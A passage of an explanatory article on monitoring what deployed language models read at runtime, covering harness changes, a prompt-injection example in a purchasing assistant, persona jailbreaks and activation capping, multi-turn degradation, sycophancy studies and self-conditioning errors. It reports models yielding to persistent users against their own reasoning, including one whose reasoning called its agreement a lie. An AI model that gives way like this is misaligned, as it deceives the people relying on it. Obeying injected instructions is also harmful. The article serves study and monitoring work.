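# Monitoring what a deployed AI system takes in at runtime

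## What a deployed model reads while it runs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which continuations it produces, and a company that offers the model to the public normally leaves them unchanged until it releases a new version. The text the model continues, however, changes all the time. It includes users' messages, the system's own earlier answers, and search results, files and records from connected services. All material that reaches a deployed model while it is in use is called runtime input, to distinguish it from training data. An assistant can behave differently from one day to the next even though its weights are the same, usually because its runtime input has changed. Monitoring runtime inputs means recording and examining them to find out why a system behaves as it does and to notice when its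 behaviour is changing.

### Tokens, context and the harness

Software first converts text into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model produces new tokens in response. The context is all the tokens the model has before it at that moment, and its maximum length is the context window. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's description of the company's coding agent, points out that the window has to hold the output as well as the input. A context usually opens with a system prompt, in which the operator of the service sets out the model's role and rules.

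The amount of text a model reads matters, as well as the content. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how all models recall information less accurately as the number of tokens grows, though to different degrees. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites reported accuracy losses of 14 to 85% on long contexts that still contained all the relevant information.

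The harness, the software around the model, assembles the model's context, runs the tools that the model requests and brings back the results. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a harness's tasks include deciding what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its state and when it stops. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) observes that the word "harness" has no settled definition. Some writers reserve "scaffold" for the material that exists before the model runs, but that distinction is hard to maintain because the harness keeps rebuilding the material at runtime. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) takes the narrower view that every part of a harness ultimately serves to manage context, with the aim of supplying, at each step, everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. This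 view suits the study of monitoring because it focuses on the one place through which all inputs pass.

Anthropic briefly defines an agent as a model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model selects an action, receives the result and then selects the next action.

### The loop

At step t the model reads a context c_t and produces an output y_t, and the harness then builds the next context. In two lines:

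y_t ∼ π_θ(· | c_t)

c_{t+1} = H(c_t, y_t, o_t, u_{t+1})

Here π_θ is the model with weights θ. Given the context, it assigns a probability to every possible output, and ∼ means that the system draws y_t at random according to those probabilities. H is the harness, o_t is the result of any tool that y_t called, and u_{t+1} is the user's next message. Either of the last two may be empty. The weights θ have no time index because nothing in the loop changes them. For a given model and settings, a difference between two outputs therefore comes from a difference in c or from chance in the draw. The same instruction given twice may produce different results by chance alone, so one odd answer is weak evidence that the context differed.

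A deployed model's context starts with the system prompt, and three kinds of input then add to it. Users supply messages, attached files and standing instructions. The model also reads its own earlier outputs, including its reasoning, summaries, notes for later use and visible answers. Tools return results, which may be anything from a web page to an error message.

Consider a purchasing assistant with a spending limit. An employee asks it for six toner cartridges. The first context, c_1, holds the company's system prompt, a description of the available tools and the employee's request. The model's output y_1 is a line of reasoning followed by a call to the catalogue search. The harness runs the search and receives a price, o_1. The employee has typed nothing further, so u_2 is empty, and the second context looks like this:

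| Words in the second context | Who wrote them | How they arrived |
|---|---|---|
| "Orders above £500 need a manager's approval." | The company | System prompt |
| Descriptions of the search and ordering tools | The developers of the tools | Harness, at the start |
| "We are out of toner. Please get six cartridges." | The employee | User message |
| "I should check the price first", and the search request | The model | Its own output, y_1 |
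| "Black toner, £95 each." | The supplier | Tool result, o_1 |

Six cartridges come to £570, so the assistant ought to ask for approval. If the supplier had charged £80 each on Monday, the total would have been £480 and the order would have gone through without approval. The employee's request, the rule and the model's weights are the same in both cases, and only the price, which an outside supplier sets, is different. The supplier's page could also contain a sentence saying that trade customers need no approval. If someone planted that sentence for the assistant to obey, it is an indirect prompt injection.

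Codex follows the same scheme, and its H normally appends. After a tool call, the harness adds the model's reasoning, the call and the tool's output to the end of the old prompt and sends everything again, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Each request to the server is stateless, in Bolin's term, meaning that it carries the whole conversation and does not rely on a copy stored there. One user message may set off hundreds of tool calls. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version (compaction).

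Codex also labels each message with a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. System ranks first, followed by developer, user and assistant. However, a role doesn't reliably show who wrote a message. Before the user's first message, the Codex harness inserts a description of the working directory and sometimes standing instructions gathered from several sources, both with the role "user". Systems that divide work among several agents make the sources of input even harder to tell apart. Anthropic describes sub-agents that use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The lead agent receives that summary much as it would a tool result, although a model wrote it.

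### When the harness changes

The operator can change H overnight, and users may then blame the model. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product and reports that the service running the model was unaffected.

One change lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that governs how long the model reasons before it acts. Another altered the context. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the history as a record of why it made each edit and tool call. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour's pause, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less of that record, and users saw it forget things, repeat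 itself and choose odd tools. The third change told the model, in the system prompt, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task required more. Anthropic found no harm from this instruction in several weeks of internal tests. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to measure their effect, and found that the instruction lowered the score on one of them by 3%.

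The changes reached different groups of users on different dates, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. This is the company's account of its own product, based on internal evidence, but it fits what outside researchers have found in a controlled setting.

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, kept one model fixed and varied only the harness. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding harness, twice each on the same 50 software bugs. The share of bugs fixed ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend from older releases to newer ones. Some of that spread must be noise, because two runs of the same bug under the same release disagreed in 12.3% of cases. By a rough calculation, that much disagreement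 would spread the fix rates of even 35 identical harnesses over about ten percentage points. Token use showed a strong upward trend across the releases (a rank correlation of 0.74). Between two releases a day apart, it rose by 52% while the fix rate stayed at 26%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues link the jump to two edits, one to the search tools and the other to the form in which the model receives tool results. Both edits had passed the project's automated checks, which did not measure token use.

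### What ends with the session and what lasts

Much runtime input lasts only for one session. When a user opens a new session, the harness starts again from the system prompt, and the previous conversation has no further effect unless the system has stored some of it. Stored material that later sessions read is called memory. For instance, Claude Code loads files of standing instructions at the start of a session, and an agent can write notes to a file and consult them after its context has been cleared. Anthropic mentions an agent that played Pokémon and used such notes to keep tallies across thousands of game steps.

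An agent's effects on its surroundings last too. A coding agent's main product is often the code it leaves on the user's machine, and a file it edits on Monday may come back as a tool result on Tuesday. The toner order stays in the company's records, where a model in another session may look it up and treat it as a precedent. The cause of a behaviour can therefore lie in a session that has already ended.

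User data also affects behaviour through a separate training loop, in which a developer collects conversations or ratings, derives a training signal from them and produces new weights θ. This commonly takes weeks or months, whereas a step of the runtime loop takes seconds or minutes. OpenAI made five major updates to its model GPT-4o in roughly the first year after launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the April 2025 update went wrong. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes had together weakened the main signal that kept such behaviour in check. OpenAI used both loops to fix the problem. It edited the system prompt on the Sunday night,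 which quickly reduced much of the effect, and on the Monday it began restoring the earlier weights, which took around 24 hours.

The interval can be much shorter. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the software company Cursor uses user interactions to train a new version of its coding model Composer as often as every five hours. At one stage this training taught Composer to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written. The rate of edits fell until the company changed the reward. Someone who saw only the conversations might have attributed the change to the users rather than to the training. At this pace, the model may have different weights from one day to the next, so a log of inputs is of limited use unless it also records which weights were running. Deployed models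 usually have fixed weights, but they don't have to. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment, not yet independently replicated, in which a model edited some of its own weights and gained at best 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems.

### Watching inputs and watching outputs

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "monitoring" to mean any measurement of a system after it has gone into at least partial operation. A monitor, which can be a person or a program, examines records of the system in use and raises alarms. It may look at the contexts c_t, the outputs y_t, or the actions that follow from them, and each gives different information.

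Monitoring inputs can catch a corrupted instruction before the system acts on it. Chen and colleagues describe a coding agent whose task was to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. A summary then replaced the agent's history and misstated the task as removing the calls everywhere. The agent followed the summary and broke the code. Its actions were consistent with its new context, so they alone gave no sign of an error until the tests failed. Comparing the summary with the history it replaced would have revealed the false instruction. In the Claude Code case, likewise, users could see the forgetfulness but not the missing reasoning that caused it. A monitor would have needed the text that finally reached the model to find the gap, because the harness attached a setting to each request that made the server discard the older reasoning.

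A record of inputs doesn't show what the model does with them. The assistant may read a hostile web page and ignore it, or mishandle an ordinary request. Because the same context c_t can lead to different outputs, the record shows at most what made an action likely. The operator has to check the outputs and actions to learn whether the £570 order went out. Changing the model's weights leaves no trace in the context, and lowering its reasoning effort may not either. The operator may also be unable to read parts of the context it records. Codex, for example, sends earlier reasoning back to the model in encrypted form, with a readable summary beside it.

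### Drift

Drift is a gradual departure of a model's behaviour from a stated goal, a rule or its usual manner as the context changes, while the weights stay the same. Statisticians also use the term "data drift" when a system's inputs differ from those before its deployment. This change in inputs may or may not change the system's behaviour.

A system has to respond to its context to be useful, so a change in behaviour is not by itself a fault. The purchasing assistant that orders at once on Monday and asks for approval on Tuesday is still following its rule. If a manager approves a long run of orders slightly above the limit and the assistant then places the next one without asking, it breaks the rule, even though that order may look much like the ones before it. A monitor can tell the two cases apart because the system prompt states the limit as a figure. There is no such figure for tone,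 caution or a usual way of working, so somebody has to establish what is normal (the baseline) and how large a deviation should count (the threshold). Rao and colleagues found that practitioners still list both among the gaps in current monitoring.

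## How a user's messages change a chatbot within one conversation

A chatbot's usual manner is harder to check than a spending limit, but Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure it inside the model. A model processes text in successive stages called layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Each list marks a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable traits. Lu and colleagues looked for the direction that separates the helpful assistant a chatbot normally plays from the other characters it can play. This requires access to the activations, so they used three open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

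### Finding the Assistant Axis

The researchers used another language model to help them list 275 roles, ranging from consultant and reviewer to jester, ghost and hive. For each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under each of five system prompts instructing it to play the part, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A language model judge rated how fully each answer played the role, and the researchers discarded answers that didn't play it. They averaged the middle layer's activations over the remaining answers to obtain a vector for the role. They did the same for the model's default behaviour, using answers it gave with no system prompt or with a plain one such as "Respond as yourself".

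Principal component analysis, a standard method, finds the directions along which a set of points is most spread out. The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lay towards one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other, with the default assistant close to the consultants' extreme. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more simply, as a difference between two averages:

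v = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

A reply's position is the projection of its average activation h onto this direction, written ⟨h, v⟩. A higher value means a more assistant-like reply.

To test whether the direction influences behaviour or merely accompanies it, the researchers added multiples of v to the activations while the model was writing. Pushing away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt an identity. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen, but under this push it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that assign the model a character willing to help with something harmful.

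### Which messages move a model

Lu and colleagues then measured whole conversations, with another model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical talk about AI. The tested model had no system prompt. It stayed within its normal range during coding and writing, with slight drift. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, its average position moved steadily away from the assistant end and finished much lower. The pattern held for all three models tested, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

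Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the assistant end. Their positions were low after users disclosed emotional distress, asked for writing in a particular voice, demanded to know what the model's experience was like, or complained that the model was hedging.

The most useful result for monitoring inputs comes from a regression on about 15,000 user messages per model. The researchers converted each message into a vector that represents its meaning and used it to predict the position of the reply. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10).

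A reply's position seems to depend largely on the message it answers, rather than on drift that builds up by itself with each turn. If so, therapy-like conversations drift because users' messages become more personal and the replies change in response.

The low figure for change might suggest that messages barely move the model, but it is roughly what one should expect if only the latest message matters. Suppose the position of reply t is p_t = f(u_t) + e_t, where f(u_t) is the part that depends on the user's message u_t, and e_t is chance. The change is then

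p_t − p_{t−1} = f(u_t) − f(u_{t−1}) + e_t − e_{t−1}

Successive messages tend to be similar, so the two f terms partly cancel and the change is mostly chance. If the R² for position is 0.65 and successive values of f have a correlation of 0.5, the latest message accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the change.

However, the user's messages depend on the conversation. Someone who receives an intimate reply may write something more intimate back, and the next reply then moves further from the assistant end. The conversation can therefore drift even if the model's earlier position has no direct effect on its next one. The regression can't separate the effect of a message from that of the history it reflects. Since the data cover four domains, part of the regression's success may also come from distinguishing coding questions from confessions. A cleaner test would send the same message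 after different conversation histories.

One of the study's examples comes close to such a test. A jailbreak in the first message made Qwen play a broker in insider trading, and its replies began far from the assistant end. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and these requests brought its replies back to the normal range even though the jailbreak was still in the context. Qwen had consistently given unethical advice earlier, but it now refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the runs.

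The user's latest message is therefore a good guide to where the chatbot's next reply will fall. To explain why the user's messages are changing, a monitor needs both sides of the conversation.

### From position to harm, and activation capping

A low position makes harmful answers more likely but isn't harmful in itself. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten innocuous questions to produce 2,750 opening turns, then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions in separate runs. The further the opening reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model answered harmfully. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation in harm. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, but distance alone doesn't reliably predict harm. The angel and the demon lie about equally far from the assistant,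 yet the demon gave more harmful answers. An alarm that went off at every low position would flag a good deal of harmless role-play.

The researchers also used the axis to intervene. Activation capping changes the activations whenever a position falls below a chosen threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

For example, if τ = 5 and v has length one, a projection of 7 makes the minimum 0, so nothing changes. A projection of 3 makes the minimum −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. Despite its name, the method sets a lower limit on the projection. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, which is about the average for the default assistant. They applied the formula at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

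Capping cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. These jailbreaks had succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so perhaps a quarter to a third would still work. Performance held up on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the researchers chose this setting from many by its results on these tests, so those results probably overstate how well it works. Capping also needs access to activations, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have.

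The evidence that capping corrects drift within a conversation is thinner, consisting of a few conversations that the researchers replayed with the same user messages. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user who believed he was uncovering a new kind of mind, but with capping it answered with suitable caution. In another, Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it identified the signs of serious distress. A real user might have reacted differently to the changed replies. None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and none used a separate reasoning stage, so the results may not apply to leading commercial systems.

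### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A user can also lower a model's performance on ordinary tasks just by spreading the instructions over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) divided each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions came from existing tests in programming, database queries, tool use, mathematics, table description and summarising. One problem is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready, then gives the other facts one message at a time. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

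Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations, with ten runs per instruction in each format. When the pieces of an instruction arrived together as a list in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording itself did little harm. When the pieces arrived one by one, performance fell by an average of 39%. Scores at the 90th percentile of repeated runs fell by only 16%, but the models became much less consistent, as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction across just two messages was enough to produce the effect.

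The conversations suggest that this happened because models often proposed a full solution before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions and then built on their own faulty attempts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. When each new message repeated all the earlier information, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to only 65.3, compared with 93.0 when it received the complete instruction at once. Good and bad runs still differed by around 30 points when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, was set to zero.

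The loss is smaller in newer models but persists. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 627 divided instructions on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 0.137 and Grok 4.5's by 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. Grok scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss.

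Li and colleagues also tested how much of the loss came from the models' own replies. They kept the user messages in each conversation, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. This recovered about a seventh of the average loss, so most of the loss remained even when the model couldn't see its earlier attempts. Filler of the same length as the original replies worked just as well in a smaller sample, so the shorter context probably doesn't explain the gain.

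The average effect was small, but removing the replies had large effects in both directions. It raised scores on tool-use tasks by 0.223 and lowered them on programming tasks by 0.133, presumably because earlier code was often worth keeping. On pass-or-fail tasks, about half of the conversations that had failed succeeded once the replies were removed, and 15% of those that had succeeded failed. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since repeated runs of the same edited conversation didn't always give the same result.

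In all these experiments, the user's messages followed a script or came from another model. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and found a similar drop, with GPT-5's average score falling from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. But patients' follow-up questions may be harder than their first, so the drop can't be attributed to the conversation alone.

### Agreement with a persistent user

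Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It can come from new weights, as did the flattery that followed OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, but a user can also bring it about within one conversation. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to play a confidently mistaken user for up to 25 turns. The simulated user received 100 questions based on a false fact and 100 based on a stereotype, and it challenged each reply with a new argument. A conversation counted as a collapse when the model under test asserted the false belief in its own voice as a general truth. The table gives the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by each turn.

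| Model | False fact, turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 54 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 46 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The figures for false facts include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the first answer was already wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own results may be biased. However, a human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88% of a sample of 100 turns.

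A five-turn test would have missed many failures. It is less clear whether resistance wears down, because a cumulative failure rate can only rise, and even a model with the same small chance of giving way at every challenge would collapse more often in longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 still held its position on 58 of the false facts after five turns, then gave way on 20 of them in the next five. It still held on 30 at turn 15 and gave way on only 2 of those by turn 20. The model may have given way first on the questions where it was easiest to persuade, so this doesn't rule out its resistance weakening on a single question. Tang and colleagues also scored how firmly each reply held the correct position, and found that a weakening score did not reliably predict a collapse.

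How the user argued made a large difference. With DeepSeek V4 Pro and the false facts, the collapse rate by turn 5 was 20% when the user followed a fixed script and 50% when the user adapted to each reply. A weaker position followed emotional appeals in 44.3% of cases and plain disagreement in 21.6%. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model was already wavering.

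In 50 to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues could check, depending on the model and type of question, the model gave way to the user while its reasoning still contained the correct answer. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted until turn 12, then agreed, although its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a planned correction that never appeared in the reply. A monitor with access to the reasoning could have caught the mismatch between the two.

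Few people argue like this for 25 turns, and *FIGS* (2026) criticises the set-up as near-continuous cross-examination. It also objects to older tests that count every change of answer as sycophancy, even when the user gave a good reason. Tests with less sustained pressure find smaller effects. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions with five open-weight models, 6.99% of replies in multi-turn exchanges were sycophantic, compared with 2.53% in single-turn ones. One of the five, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1% in both. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that placing a user's past interactions in the context raised agreement by 2 to 12% in three models from that year but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. Stored user profiles had larger effects in the same three models. For some models, synthetic interactions unrelated to the user raised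 agreement by a similar amount, so the mere presence of earlier conversation may be part of the cause.

### Developers' evidence on long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. The statement was based on the company's experience and gave no failure rates.

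Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI tested them on difficult conversations, based on real situations, that it selected because they were likely to cause failures. It relies on such tests partly because these conversations are rare. It estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The announcement also reports a 65% fall in unsatisfactory replies about self-harm and suicide, but it doesn't separate long conversations from short ones.

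The design of these tests affects what they can show about drift. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes its offline tests as typically very long conversations that already contain undesired replies from earlier models. These are a demanding test of whether a new model recovers from a bad history, but they don't measure how often its own replies would have led there. Tests with a simulated user who responds to each reply can measure that, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced evaluations that simulate extended conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental-health benchmarks with adversarial simulated users. Anthropic also tests Claude over several turns, explaining that a model's behaviour sometimes changes as the user shares more context.

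OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains in long single conversations. After OpenAI trained the model to connect a request with earlier warning signs, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These are internal results on deliberately difficult cases. The announcement omits the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the updated model still fails.

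## Why a loop that returns a model's own output can drift or settle

The longer a model runs, the more of its context consists of its own earlier output. Mistakes in that output can make further mistakes more likely, and habits of style or opinion can also reinforce themselves. Some of these loops keep moving away from where they started, while others soon stop changing.

### Independent errors and errors that feed back

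Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, that no step influences another, and that a single mistake spoils the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t. At 99% accuracy, 100 steps all succeed only 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task that a model completes with success rate s:

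H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. Long tasks can therefore fail often even if the model is no worse at the end than at the start. To detect whether it is getting worse, a monitor has to track the error rate per step, not just the number of failed tasks.

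Now let past errors influence new ones. Let e be the share of the earlier steps in the context that are wrong, and suppose that

chance of an error at the next step = ε + κe

Here ε is the error rate with a clean history, and κ is the strength of the feedback. The share of errors stops changing when new errors arrive at the same rate as they already occur in the context, which means e* = ε + κe*, or

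e* = ε / (1 − κ)

With ε = 0.02, the resting point is 4% for κ = 0.5 and 20% for κ = 0.9. When κ is 1 or more, the chance of a new error always exceeds the share of errors already present, so there is no resting point below 100%. This illustration uses invented numbers and is not fitted to data.

The illustration also shows how slowly a loop can settle. If the whole history stays in the context, the expected share of errors after t + 1 steps is

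e_{t+1} = (t·e_t + ε + κe_t) / (t + 1)

Starting from a clean history with ε = 0.02, this gives:

| Feedback κ | Resting point | Expected share of errors after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| 1 | None below 100% | 10.4% | 15.0% |

After 100 steps, a loop whose error rate will eventually settle at 20% looks much like one whose error rate will never settle. In a single run, random variation would hide the difference completely. An error rate that rises over 100 steps is evidence of feedback, but it doesn't show where the rise will end.

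### Do a model's errors cause more errors?

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The context contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong.

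All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Every history was the same length, so any difference had to come from the errors. Accuracy fell consistently as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because training teaches a model to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a history full of mistakes is another mistake. The same tendency is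 useful when the context contains good examples.

Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was correct, but they lost accuracy as the share of wrong earlier answers increased. In terms of the illustration, greater size kept ε low late in the run but did not remove κ.

The effect is harder to show in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that some failures resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating an earlier mistake until the task failed. These made up roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a shopping simulation, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. But they did not vary the history, so the difficulty of the task may have caused both the first mistake and the later ones.

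### Length, errors and repetition

A long history of mistakes differs from a fresh start in its length, its errors, and its repetition of a pattern that the model may copy whether or not the pattern is right. Any one of these differences can change the model's behaviour on its own.

*Slipstream* cites accuracy losses on long contexts from *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025). The researchers placed the information needed for a problem at the start of the context, the question at the end and irrelevant text in between. In a separate check, they asked the models to repeat the information and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B did this correctly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions padded to 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy in answering the questions fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when the filler was blank space,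 and when the researchers prevented the model from attending to the filler. The models had no mistakes to copy, so length alone was enough to lower their accuracy.

These results come from older models and varied widely. On the same kind of question, 30,000 blank tokens lowered GPT-4o's score by one point and Claude 3.5's by almost 68. The largest models Sinha tested had near-perfect scores with clean histories, which suggests that length matters less for some models and tasks, although their contexts may also have been shorter.

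Repeating an answer can affect a model's later answers even when the repeated answer is correct. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted answers into a conversation as if the model had already given them, then asked the same question again. In one test, the inserted answer was a correct but unusual program. In 50 attempts at each of five problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13, 3, 27, 45 and 8 different programs without the inserted program, and 1, 1, 1, 4 and 16 after five turns containing it. On questions from real users, the effect varied by model. After five copies of one of the model's own answers, the average number of distinct answers in 50 attempts fell from 49.4 to 7.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 48.5 to 45.6 for GPT-4.1.

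When the repeated answer is wrong, the same copying produces errors. Nam and colleagues gave seven small open-weight models difficult science questions with four options and inserted a randomly chosen wrong option into the history, which wasn't necessarily a mistake the model would have made by itself. A model that ignored the history would pick that option in about a third of its wrong answers. The inserted option accounted for between 45% and 87% of the models' wrong answers after two repetitions, and between 75% and 99% after ten.

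The models could be influenced more by words attributed to them than by the user's words. On controversial questions, they gave the opposite of their usual view less than 5% of the time when there was no conversation history. This rose to 18% when the user supported the opposite view and to 28% when that view appeared as the model's own earlier reply. However, people rarely ask the same question six times in one conversation, and a model might reasonably take five identical answers without a complaint as a sign that the user wants the same answer again.

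A monitor can use a fall in variety to detect that a loop is settling, but not whether it is settling on a good answer.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

In Sinha's experiment, when the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task, which may weaken its tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The context also omitted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn afresh and didn't refer to its previous answers in its reasoning.

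The protection is weaker when the task requires a model to read earlier work. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. With one wrong solution, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 89% to 88% on those problems, but it fell from 91% to 85% on 21 problems from another competition. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy stayed the same on both sets. The study used only problems that capable open-weight models solved some of the time, so the losses on easier problems are probably smaller.

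Warning the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their performance. Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, to study what the models were copying. They treated each solution as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong attempt were closer to that attempt than solutions written from scratch, even when the prompt labeled the attempt as wrong. The models tried to solve the puzzle again but reused part of the faulty structure.

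The two studies are compatible. Sinha's models saw only short totals from earlier turns and could ignore them, whereas Cheng's had to read and assess a whole faulty argument. Reasoning probably helps most when it lets a model work independently of its history.

### Drift as a resting point

Self-conditioning concerns right and wrong answers. To study drift in a broader sense, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared a model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, at every turn. Both read the same conversation and assign probabilities to what could come next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

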